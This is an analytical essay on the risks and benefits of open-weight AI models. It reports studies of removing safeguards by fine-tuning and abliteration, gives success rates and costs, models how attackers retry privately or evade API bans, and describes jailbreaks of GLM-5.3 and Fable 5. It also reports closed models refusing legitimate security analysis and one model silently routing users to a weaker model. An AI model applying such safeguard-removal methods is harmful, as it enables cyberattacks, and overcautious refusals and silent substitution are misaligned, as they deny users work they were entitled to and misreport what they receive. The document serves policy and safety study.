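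Some developers that publish weights also accept much of the argument. Thinking Machines calls release irreversible and aims for the most open option the evidence supports, and the maker of the GLM models helped write the framework that would suspend releases of models in the red zone. Commercial interest is a better reason to distrust a company's judgement of particular models than to dismiss the argument. A closed laboratory profits when an independent body finds open models dangerous, while an open-weight developer profits when its own committee finds them safe. DeepSeek draws its committee from its own management and staff, and Yicai Global reports that inviting outside experts is optional.

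## The view that weights should be released because defenders and researchers need them

Any scheme that limits a model to vetted users can shut out people who need it for defence. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack records with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained live attack commands. The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the analysis took hours instead of days.

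In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng treats the episode as a clear example of open models making defence easier, and argues that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". People who share this view see a successful jailbreak as a reason to repair the model, warn its users and strengthen defences elsewhere, but not as a sufficient reason to withhold the weights. They also argue that researchers learn from open weights, that some jailbreaks work on closed models too, and that it is dangerous to let a few companies or governments control the technology.

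### Defenders outside the trusted-partner schemes

Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, defended the release of GLM-5.3 on similar grounds in August 2026. Anthropic had first shared Mythos through a restricted scheme called Project Glasswing. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued advanced defensive tools should also reach open-source developers and small security teams. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) quotes Z.ai's call for "an open shield". Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects for more.

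Z.ai could run those scans without publishing any weights, so they are better evidence for giving defenders wide access than for public release. Having the weights gives defenders more control. Hugging Face could keep its attack records and credentials on its own machines, and one of the companies that might otherwise have received them was the source of the attack. Defenders with the weights can also retrain the model. Thinking Machines notes that the winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Defenders can also remove refusals that get in their way, using the same methods as an attacker.

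OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved organisations access to their strongest cyber models. If Hugging Face had joined such a scheme beforehand, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, but a company under attack has no time to apply. Ordinary customers face growing restrictions, and SC Media quotes a security practitioner who still uses an older Claude model because the safeguards on newer ones "increasingly block legitimate analysis".

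But GLM-5.2 was already public, and it was several months behind the best closed models. Hugging Face's experience is therefore a better reason to have capable open models than to publish the next, more dangerous one. To justify publishing it, supporters have to show that a stronger model would help defenders at least as much as attackers.

### Whether defenders can act as fast as attackers

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tested how quickly an attacker could exploit a flaw that defenders had already fixed. Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before it sends the update to users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of six recent versions of Firefox. It succeeded against all six, and each attack could read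 files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Computing for each version cost about $1,000, and preparatory work brought the total above $100,000. A similar effort against Google's Chrome browser failed.

Firefox now ships updates every week. Even if every fix went into the next update, fixes would wait three and a half days on average, so an attacker who needed 12 hours would have three days left to use the flaw. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them.

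The experiment is mixed evidence on open weights. The researchers used GLM-5.3 through commercial services, none of which blocked them, so part of the problem was poorly guarded hosting. They also reported a previously unknown flaw that the model had exploited, and Mozilla fixed it. Lambert adds that finding such a flaw is only one step in an attack, since the attacker must still get people to visit the page.

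Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that restricted access gave defenders a valuable head start. They report that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. They believe GLM-5.3 has since made malicious actors significantly more capable, though they accept that it can also help defenders. Anthropic's count and Z.ai's are not directly comparable, but Glasswing shows that defenders can find many flaws without public weights. Glasswing does less for non-members that have to protect themselves.

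Defenders may be held back more by repairing flaws than by finding them. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that favours openness, notes that Mythos finds flaws much faster than organisations can repair them. It recommends that governments spend more on repair and resilience, but the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. If repair is the bottleneck, giving everyone a better tool for finding flaws could help attackers more than defenders, at least for a while.

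In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Both are probably right, but about different defenders. A browser maker can protect millions of people with one automatic update, while a hospital may depend on old equipment that is hard to replace.

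The evidence on how dangerous open models are has also changed quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, in a July 2026 test by the US and British AI safety institutes, the open-weight Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. The following month, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54% on the same benchmark, against 32% for Kimi K3.

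Some supporters of openness reply that governments have already lost the chance to keep these abilities from attackers. Uren (2026) draws this conclusion from a June warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. If he is right, restrictions mainly hold back defenders who obey them. This argument is weaker for biology, where Anthropic fears that building defences would take years.

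### What researchers learn from open weights

Researchers with white-box access found that refusals are shallow. Refusal training, for instance, mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Thinking Machines argues that the researchers could learn this only because the weights were open for them to study directly.

Developers have their own models' weights, so they could have made the same discoveries that outside researchers made with released weights. OpenAI's staff, for example, tested a version of gpt-oss with its refusals removed before releasing the model's weights. But developers choose which of their findings to publish, and outsiders can't check those findings without the weights.

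A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit security research group, ran such a check on 21 popular open-weight models and was able to tamper with every one, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The team published its testing tool, TamperBench, so that others could improve it. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, called the results "sobering" but said open-weight models "remain essential to AI research and accountability". The team called for stronger defences and for governments to assess models more rigorously before buying them.

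Closed models are harder for outsiders to examine. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused SaferAI's hacking tasks so consistently that the group could not finish its test, whereas GLM-5.2 refused none. Claude's refusals protect well against casual misuse, but they prevented SaferAI from measuring what the model could do for someone who got past them.

Much of this research would still be needed if developers kept their weights private, because closed models rely on refusal training too, and a thief could steal their weights. One objection to releasing weights for this research is that researchers don't need the most dangerous models to study how safeguards work. They discovered how shallow refusals are by studying models much weaker than today's. Safeguards that hold in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need access to both, but that doesn't require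 giving the public both.

### Vetted access for researchers

Thinking Machines suggests giving vetted safety researchers white-box access before any public release, and compares their work to crash-testing cars. If the terms allowed these researchers to inspect and retrain the model freely, they could run the same experiments as with public weights. But they would lose some independence and scale, and their results would be harder to replicate.

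A developer that controls access can turn away a critic or limit what researchers do. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards redirected requests to a weaker model, without telling the user, if the user might be training other models on its answers. Researchers cannot trust their results if they don't know which model produced them. AI researchers were angry, and according to the Stimson Center, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the launch.

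Governments can also interfere with vetted access. If an order like the US one against foreign use of Fable had covered such access, it could have broken up the Waterloo team, which had members in Canada, the United States and Switzerland.

The Waterloo team could also download all 21 models without asking anyone. Under vetted access, it would have needed permission from each developer, and so would any other team that wanted to repeat the work. Admitting more researchers would help, but each one who receives a copy might leak it. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with ten recipients and about 63% with a hundred. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers reduces this risk but lets the developer watch the research and end it.

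Vetted access could work better if an independent body chose the researchers, guaranteed their right to publish and gave a second team access to check important results. No published study seems to have measured how much research would still be lost. The loss would probably be smallest for intensive work on a single frontier model, which few teams have the computing power to do, and greatest for broad surveys like Waterloo's, though those can use less dangerous models whose weights are already public. The need for research is therefore a reason to maintain a good supply of open models, but not to release the weights of every frontier model.

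### What a jailbreak result justifies

People jailbreak closed models too. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which each work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a jailbreak were enough reason not to release a model, many closed models could not be released either.

The US government came close to applying that rule in June 2026. According to the Stimson Center, Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak of Fable, and the White House responded with the order against foreign use. Anthropic found the order so complicated to follow that it withdrew Fable and Mythos for everyone. The center considers such restrictions excessive and likely to worsen security in the long run.

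Closed models vary in how easily they can be jailbroken, and their providers can repair them. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but the difference is large. The copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded mostly can't be repaired, which leaves issuing warnings and strengthening defences.

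Supporters of openness are still right that a jailbreak result is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It shows that a safeguard fails, but the resulting harm depends on what the model can do, what attackers already have and how well others can defend themselves. Waterloo's team defeated the safeguards of all 21 models it tested, so knowing that a safeguard can fail does not help a developer tell a dangerous release from a harmless one. People who would keep dangerous models closed can accept this, because they would withhold only models that could do serious damage. The two sides disagree about whether the benefits of openness can ever justify publishing such a model.

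### Control by a few companies or governments

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, thinks open models might protect against a concentration of power. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that she considers this the clearest argument for them. The withdrawal of Fable illustrates the point, because no one could have taken GLM-5.2 away from people who had already downloaded it. This permanence protects users from losing a model they depend on, though it also makes a dangerous release more worrying.

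Ng accuses closed laboratories of spreading fear to get rules that protect them from competition. Lawfare cites one unnamed source close to the Trump administration who claims that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every three to five months. Other companies have a commercial interest in openness. Lambert (2026) notes in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on a Saturday, the day after the order against Fable, and seemed eager to profit from researchers' anger at Anthropic.

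Public weights spread the use of a model more than the ability to build one. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and everyone else depends on them to keep releasing weights. Open models also lag closed ones. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched what the best closed models could do about half a year earlier. An open model that far behind gives customers an alternative if a provider cuts them off, but it may not restrain a company or government that uses its lead aggressively.

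This lag also makes compromise possible, because a short delay preserves most of the protection that open models provide. The Stimson Center concedes that temporary restrictions may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, but objects to making them permanent. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by about two weeks for security testing.

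## Whether white-box jailbreaks add anything once an attacker can fine-tune

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can jailbreak the model or fine-tune it. Fine-tuning can do more, because it can teach the model new skills as well as stop it from refusing. A white-box jailbreak involves no training, so it can only bring out what the model has already learned. For example, OpenAI's staff retrained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests and to do better at dangerous tasks, and a jailbreak could have achieved only the first.

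An attacker who only wants to remove a model's refusals will use whichever method costs less. If *F* is the cost of doing so by fine-tuning and *J* is the cost of a white-box jailbreak, the jailbreak saves the attacker

$$F - \min(F, J)$$

The dollar figures in this example include the value of an attacker's time and skill and of any ability the model loses, as well as money spent. If fine-tuning costs $500 and the jailbreak costs $800, the jailbreak saves nothing. If the jailbreak costs $20, it saves $480, which matters to a release decision only if some people could cause harm for $20 but not for $500. The saving would be much larger if a defence made fine-tuning very expensive but did nothing to stop the jailbreak.

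### How reliably fine-tuning removes refusals

The broadest evidence on fine-tuning comes from *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team, led by the University of Waterloo, used its tool of the same name to tamper with 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences.

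The team attacked every model in nine ways. Six fine-tuned the model on harmful material. Two fine-tuned it on harmless material, to see whether ordinary customisation would weaken its refusals by accident. The ninth, the only white-box jailbreak in the set, altered the model's internal activity without training.

An attack that fails with one choice of settings may succeed with another, so the team tried 40 versions of each attack on each model, or 7,560 trials in all. For each combination of attack and model, they kept the version that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. A model that started at 45% could fall no lower than 40.5%. When the team removed this limit, one attack made a Qwen model highly compliant but cut its score from 59% to 18%.

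An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. The table gives the average scores for the six attacks that used harmful training material.

| Attack | Average harmfulness score across 21 models |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, most effective version | 0.84 |
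| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, second version | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, third version | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning is fine-tuning that borrows ideas from jailbreak research. Its most effective version scored higher than every other attack on 14 of the 21 models, but it beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.02 on average, so an attacker who didn't know about it would have lost very little. The white-box jailbreak had a comparatively mild effect on the models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Even fine-tuning on harmless material made the models more willing to give harmful answers.

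Models of similar size differed little. The undefended ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters all reached between 0.86 and 0.90 under their worst attack. Qwen models that had been through the developer's later training were slightly harder to corrupt than the raw versions. At 4 billion parameters, they averaged 0.76 under the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the raw version. Later training made Llama models easier to corrupt, apparently because it had taught them to write better answers, including harmful ones.

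The defences also made little difference. One lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Another gave some protection against accidental damage but almost none against deliberate attacks. The team then applied seven defences itself to each of three models, and none of the resulting 21 models both resisted the attacks and kept its abilities.

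The University of Waterloo announced these results as weaknesses in "leading" models, although most of the models were small by current standards. The team's preliminary tests on two larger models suggest that size alone offers no protection. After fine-tuning on harmful material, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion scored 0.93, each higher than the 8-billion-weight model from the same family under the same attack.

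If fine-tuning can remove the refusals of every model tested, white-box jailbreaks can do little to increase the number of models whose refusals attackers can remove. But TamperBench left out the most popular white-box jailbreak, and its scores do not measure the money, time or skill each attack would take outside a laboratory.

### Cost, time and skill

That popular method, abliteration, edits the weights without training the model. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become much easier. The law firm Akerman describes a tool that automates the process, needs no specialist knowledge and finishes within minutes on consumer hardware.

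People who share stripped models seem to prefer abliteration. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, and they outnumbered models stripped by other methods, according to the same public-radio story, as carried by WYSU (2026). This is fairly good evidence that abliteration is easier than fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that it makes attacks more likely, because many people who made or downloaded these models may have had no harmful purpose.

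Fine-tuning can also be quick. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used at most 128 examples and 16 rounds of adjustment to recover knowledge that developers had tried to erase from a model with 8 billion weights. A run that short probably takes minutes on suitable hardware. Fine-tuning still needs training examples and extra memory, so abliteration's main advantages are that it takes less skill and works on cheaper equipment.

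These advantages probably matter most for small models. Someone with a laptop and no training in machine learning may be able to abliterate a small model but not fine-tune it. The most dangerous models are too large for a laptop, and anyone who can afford to run one can usually afford to remove its safeguards. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), an account of Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, puts the cost of removing that model's safeguards at about $1,200. Even a free white-box jailbreak would save an attacker little more than 1% of the $100,000 or more that Epoch AI's researchers spent on attacking Firefox with the same model.

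Some attackers need neither white-box jailbreaks nor fine-tuning, since the simple techniques that Fasano and colleagues tried usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. When a model's refusals are that weak, a cheaper way of removing them helps attackers very little.

### How much ability survives

A white-box jailbreak would add more danger if it left a model noticeably more capable than fine-tuning does. This is plausible because fine-tuning changes many weights at once and can erase some of what a model has learned, as it did with the Qwen model, whose score fell to 18%.

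Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, measured how abliteration affected a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The model's accuracy on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, fell from 68% to 67%, and its score on a test of following ordinary instructions rose slightly. Abliteration therefore seems to leave this model's general ability almost unchanged.

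Careful fine-tuning can preserve most of a model's general abilities. TamperBench found highly effective attacks on every model, even though it rejected any version that lost more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score, and OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss kept its general abilities. Abliteration might work better for a careless attacker, but a careful one can fine-tune several copies and keep the best.

General tests may miss the losses of ability that matter most. Hossain and colleagues chose MMLU-Pro partly because, when a model's score on it fell by 10% or more, its score on each of their tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions fell similarly 79% to 89% of the time. That does not show that a model which keeps its MMLU-Pro score has kept its other abilities. A model stripped of its safeguards might answer exam questions as well as before and still fail halfway through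 a long cyberattack. If one method caused more of this damage than the other, neither study would have detected it.

### Defences that work only against fine-tuning

White-box jailbreaks are most worth considering separately when a developer has hardened a model against fine-tuning. Some defences train a model to keep refusing after further training, while others make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. Either kind could make fine-tuning harder without making jailbreaks harder.

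Kuo and colleagues tested fine-tuning and abliteration on the same Llama model. Without a defence, the model complied with 77% of harmful requests after fine-tuning and 99% after abliteration. The best of five existing defences lowered compliance after fine-tuning by 26 percentage points, but all five left the model vulnerable to abliteration. The paper's own defence, which trains the model to withstand abliteration, lowered compliance after abliteration by 34 points but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with the best existing defence brought compliance down to 43% after fine-tuning and 67% after abliteration.

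A defence against one attack thus gives no assurance against the other, and a developer who tests only fine-tuning could badly overestimate how well a model's safeguards will last. The size of the gap is less certain, because the paper's main experiments counted abliteration as successful on a request if any of up to 96 differently altered copies of the model complied. Against one defence, the success rate ranged from 8% to 84% across sets of test requests with a single copy chosen in advance, and from 73% to 96% with all the copies. An attacker can keep many copies, but someone who downloads a model with its safeguards already removed usually gets one.

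*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, supports the general finding with different models. It covers a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, a 1.7-billion-weight model trained for safety from the start, and a 1-billion-weight Llama model with a safeguard meant to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model. The evaluation used two kinds of attack that need no training, one that changed the model's input text and one that changed its internal activity. Both could substantially raise the rate of harmful answers, even from models with safeguards against fine-tuning. The paper recommends testing models at the level of prompts, internal activity and weights before release.

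So far this has not made much difference to what attackers can do, because the defences in TamperBench failed against strong fine-tuning too. The measured strength of a defence depends heavily on how strong the test attack is. One defence cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weakened fine-tuning attack, but under the full-strength attack the score was at least 0.82, whether or not the defence was retuned. A tester who ran only the weak attack would have wrongly concluded that attackers needed a white-box jailbreak.

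If a future defence withstood determined fine-tuning, a white-box jailbreak that defeated it would be decisive evidence against any release that relied on it. But a jailbreak cannot bring out dangerous knowledge that a model never learned, for instance because its developer filtered the training data. The developer of such a model would have to worry mainly about attackers teaching it that knowledge.

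### What tampering reveals about attacks by prompt

Attacks that add little for an attacker can still help a tester, who can't know whether someone will later find a better prompt. Che and colleagues examined whether testers can get earlier warning of such prompts by tampering with the model.

Researchers began with a Llama model that correctly answered 70% of a set of questions on hazardous biology. They used eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to erase particular knowledge, to produce 64 weakened versions, and added one that others had published. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

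The most successful unlearning method brought the model's accuracy down to 26%, about what it would get by guessing among four answers. The best prompt attack raised this to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A tester who tried only prompt attacks would therefore have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering restored accuracy to at least 57% for seven of the eight methods. The exception had left its model barely able to write fluently.

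A developer can also use a fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of the most that prompt attacks might achieve, though there are occasional exceptions. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. In a harder test, the UK's AI Security Institute supplied a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

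Models that were more vulnerable to attacks on their internal activity also tended to be more vulnerable to ordinary prompt attacks. When Che and colleagues added tampering results to prompt results to predict how a model would do under its worst prompt attack, the correlation between prediction and outcome rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The improvement was useful but modest, with the predictions accounting for about 69% of the variation between models instead of 59%.

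The evidence is also limited. Every model in the study was derived from the same Llama model, and the link between tampering and prompt attacks was weaker for the institute's private attack. In a parallel experiment on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, the team found no clear correlation with ordinary prompt attacks, which they attributed to the small number of models.

The study gives developers who plan to publish weights a strong reason to test with fine-tuning and a weaker reason to add white-box jailbreaks. These jailbreaks may be more useful to a developer that keeps its weights private, because its customers can attack only through prompts and it needs to know which weaknesses they might find next. White-box research could therefore be as informative about the safety of a company's closed models as about the danger of releasing weights.

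### One stripped copy can serve many people

The cost comparison so far has assumed that each attacker strips the model alone. In practice, one skilled person can do it and upload the result. If stripping a model costs *C* once, *N* people use the copy, and each spends *d* on downloading and running it, the cost per person is

$$\frac{C}{N} + d$$

Suppose fine-tuning costs $1,200 and a white-box jailbreak costs $20 (both prices are invented). The table shows each person's share of the cost of stripping the model's safeguards.

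| People who use the copy | Share if someone fine-tuned it | Share if someone jailbroke it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | $20 |
| 100 | $12 | $0.20 |
| 10,000 | $0.12 | $0.002 |

The jailbreak saves one person working alone $1,180. If 10,000 users share one fine-tuned model, it saves each of them less than 12 cents, which is trivial beside the cost of running a large model. Most users pay nothing for the fine-tuning, because whoever removed the model's safeguards gives it away.

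Stokel-Walker found that by November 2026, the thousands of stripped models on Hugging Face included versions of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and a recent DeepSeek model. One maker claims its copy of GLM-5.3 refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. West Point's Combating Terrorism Center describes a pilot test of how models respond to terrorist misuse, which found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on abliterated models. Users may not need their own hardware. Gizmodo reports that a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration has launched a model based on GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards, and advertises it for offensive cyber work.

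Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. They do not clearly cover a model stripped of its safeguards for general use. The developer of one stripping tool told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine", and security testers have legitimate reasons to want such a model. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking but left similarly advertised models online.

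Stricter enforcement would make the cost of stripping a model matter again. If every large hosting site removed stripped copies quickly, many people would have to strip a model themselves, as in the first row of the table. A $20 jailbreak that needs no expertise would then let many people do so who would have been stopped by a $1,200 fine-tuning job. Takedowns therefore offer less protection as white-box jailbreaks become easier. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, draws a related distinction between determined criminals, who could strip a model anyway, and the much larger public that can download one ready-made.

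Shared fine-tuned copies are also less useful to some of the most serious attackers. A state agency or a criminal group may worry that a stranger has hidden something in the copy, and may prefer to remove the safeguards from the original model. Such attackers usually have the money and skill to fine-tune, so a cheaper jailbreak would change little for them either.

### A fair comparison on large models

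The existing studies don't settle whether white-box jailbreaks have any advantage over fine-tuning on large models, which matter most. TamperBench set the same limit on loss of general ability for every attack, but it tested mostly small models and only one white-box jailbreak. Kuo and colleagues compared abliteration directly with fine-tuning, but only on one model with 8 billion weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* tested models with up to 405 billion weights and found that removing safeguards exposed more dangerous capability as models grew, so results from small models may understate the danger for large ones.

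A better experiment would have several teams remove the safeguards from the same current large model by each method. Some teams would be experts and others novices using the usual public tools. The organisers would record the money and time each team spent, then give every modified copy the same harmful requests and the same long, difficult tasks in areas such as cybersecurity. They would score each copy separately, because taking the best answer from dozens of copies would overstate the effectiveness of whichever method produces copies most cheaply.

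They would also need to examine copies from different stages of fine-tuning. *TamperTest*, a testing framework presented at an ICLR workshop in 2026, measures a model's safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. The organisers could then compare a jailbroken copy with a fine-tuned one that refuses equally rarely, and see which kept more of its ability.

A developer would have reason to count white-box jailbreaks as a separate danger if novices succeeded with the jailbreak but failed at fine-tuning, or if the jailbroken copies were clearly better at the difficult tasks. The reason would be especially strong if the developer was relying on hosting sites to remove stripped copies. If the two methods performed about equally, the developer could use whichever was more convenient to make a stripped copy for testing. The experiment need not be expensive for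 a large laboratory. OpenAI and Thinking Machines already make fine-tuned copies that comply with harmful requests before they release a model, so they could add a jailbroken copy and run the same tests on both.

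## Whether holding the weights gives an attacker more than an API does

Someone attacking a downloaded model on a private machine can retry as often as necessary, whereas an API provider may notice a customer's failed attempts and close the account. The same attack success rate therefore gives the person with the weights a better chance of eventually succeeding.

### Private tries and monitored tries

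Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack succeeds on 5% of tries and that an attacker who has the weights runs it 60 times in private. The chance that all 60 tries fail is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Another attacker uses the same attack through an API, where each failed try carries a 20% chance of a ban. Each try then has a 5% chance of succeeding, a 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% chance of failing and costing the attacker the account, and a 76% chance of failing without consequences. After a harmless failure the attacker simply tries again, so only the other two outcomes matter, and the chance of succeeding before a ban is

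$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.19} \approx 21\%$$

The account lasts about four tries on average. A paper that reported only the 5% would be accurate for both attackers but would not show the more than fourfold difference between them.

The difference grows if the attacker needs several successes. The API attacker would have less than a 1% chance of getting three before being banned. The attacker with the weights could keep trying, and would have more than a 99% chance of getting three within 200 tries.

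These figures assume that tries are independent and that a banned attacker can't open a new account. The table shows how the chance of at least one success changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Attacker with the weights, 60 tries | API attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95% | 21% |
| Each failed API try carries only a 2% chance of a ban | 95% | 72% |
| The API attacker can use five accounts in turn | 95% | 69% |
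| The API attacker can use thirteen accounts in turn | 95% | 95% |
| The attack always works on 5% of requests and never on the rest | 5% | 5% |

In the last row the tries are not independent at all, so repeating a request never helps and privacy gives the attacker with the weights no advantage. Real attacks probably fall in between, since some requests are harder to get past a model than others. The chance of a ban is the least certain number in the example, because a provider has little reason to tell attackers how likely it is to notice them.

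### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

In September 2026, Anthropic compared the safeguards of the open-weight GLM-5.3 with those of its own hosted models. GLM-5.3 refuses a blunt request to attack a critical system. According to Vonk, the researchers tried three ways around this refusal in a simulated world, 50 times each.

| Access the technique needs | How often GLM-5.3 complied | Result on Claude through its API |
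|---|---|---|
| Sending requests | 64% | Claude refused |
| A kind of control over the model that Claude's API does not offer | 92% | Not possible |
| The weights | 100% | Not possible |

Fasano and colleagues report that none of the three techniques worked against Claude, but an API customer could attempt only one of them. For that technique, a direct comparison favours Claude by a wide margin, even though the 64% figure is uncertain by about 13 points either way with 50 runs. The other two rows are evidence about access, since a provider can block a technique by never giving customers the control it requires.

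The weights raised the success rate against GLM-5.3 from 64% to 100%, but an API attacker can make up most of that difference by retrying. If tries are independent, at least one of three succeeds about 95% of the time. Even with a 20% chance of a ban after each failure, an API attacker would succeed before being banned about 90% of the time. Having the weights therefore adds little unless the hosted version of a model is hard to break.

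The safeguards on a hosted model depend on who runs it. Z.ai told Baptista and Chen that it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Another company that hosts the model can leave out the screening and monitoring. Epoch AI's researchers used commercial services for their attack on Firefox, and those services did not block them. An API to an open-weight model may therefore give an attacker nearly as much freedom as the weights do, though the host could still keep records.

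Vonk reports that Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3, more than three times what it estimated a team that had done the job before would spend. Afterwards the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%.

Anthropic designed the test, chose the techniques and sells a competing product, and it ended its analysis by urging governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Anyone with suitable hardware can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the half of the experiment that used it. The half about Claude is harder to check, because outside researchers can send Claude requests but can't see how much of its resistance comes from the model and how much from the filters around it.

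### How well the best closed systems hold up

Claude Fable 5 is probably the best-documented example of a heavily guarded closed model. Besides training the model to refuse, Anthropic runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for harmful cybersecurity work and block it. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary of what they block usually reaches only harmless material.

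Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the jailbreak that led to the model's suspension in June. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Within about two and a half weeks, it had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often.

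When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it knew of no universal jailbreak. It expected people to find narrower ones and asked researchers to report them through the bug-bounty site HackerOne. Others had already made larger claims. 0DIN, a rival bounty programme, said in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it had collected eleven jailbreaks of Fable 5 before the publicised one. 0DIN earns money from such discoveries, and the count alone doesn't show how dangerous they were. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic responded to another researcher's claim by saying that some of the supposed answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources.

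These disputes are partly about what counts as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for cyber jailbreaks. The draft Anthropic published grades them from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grade depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort and skill it takes to use, and how easily others could get hold of it. Reviewers may raise the grade but not lower it.

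A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools gets CJS-0, the lowest grade, however easy or versatile it is. Anthropic illustrates this with an imaginary jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Every scanner detects Log4Shell today, so the same jailbreak would now get CJS-0.

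The scale is a clear improvement on attack success rate, which makes no such distinction. But it shares a weakness with marginal risk, because both depend on a baseline that changes. If a developer publishes a strong open-weight model, some jailbreaks of closed models will get a lower grade even though they are no harder to carry out.

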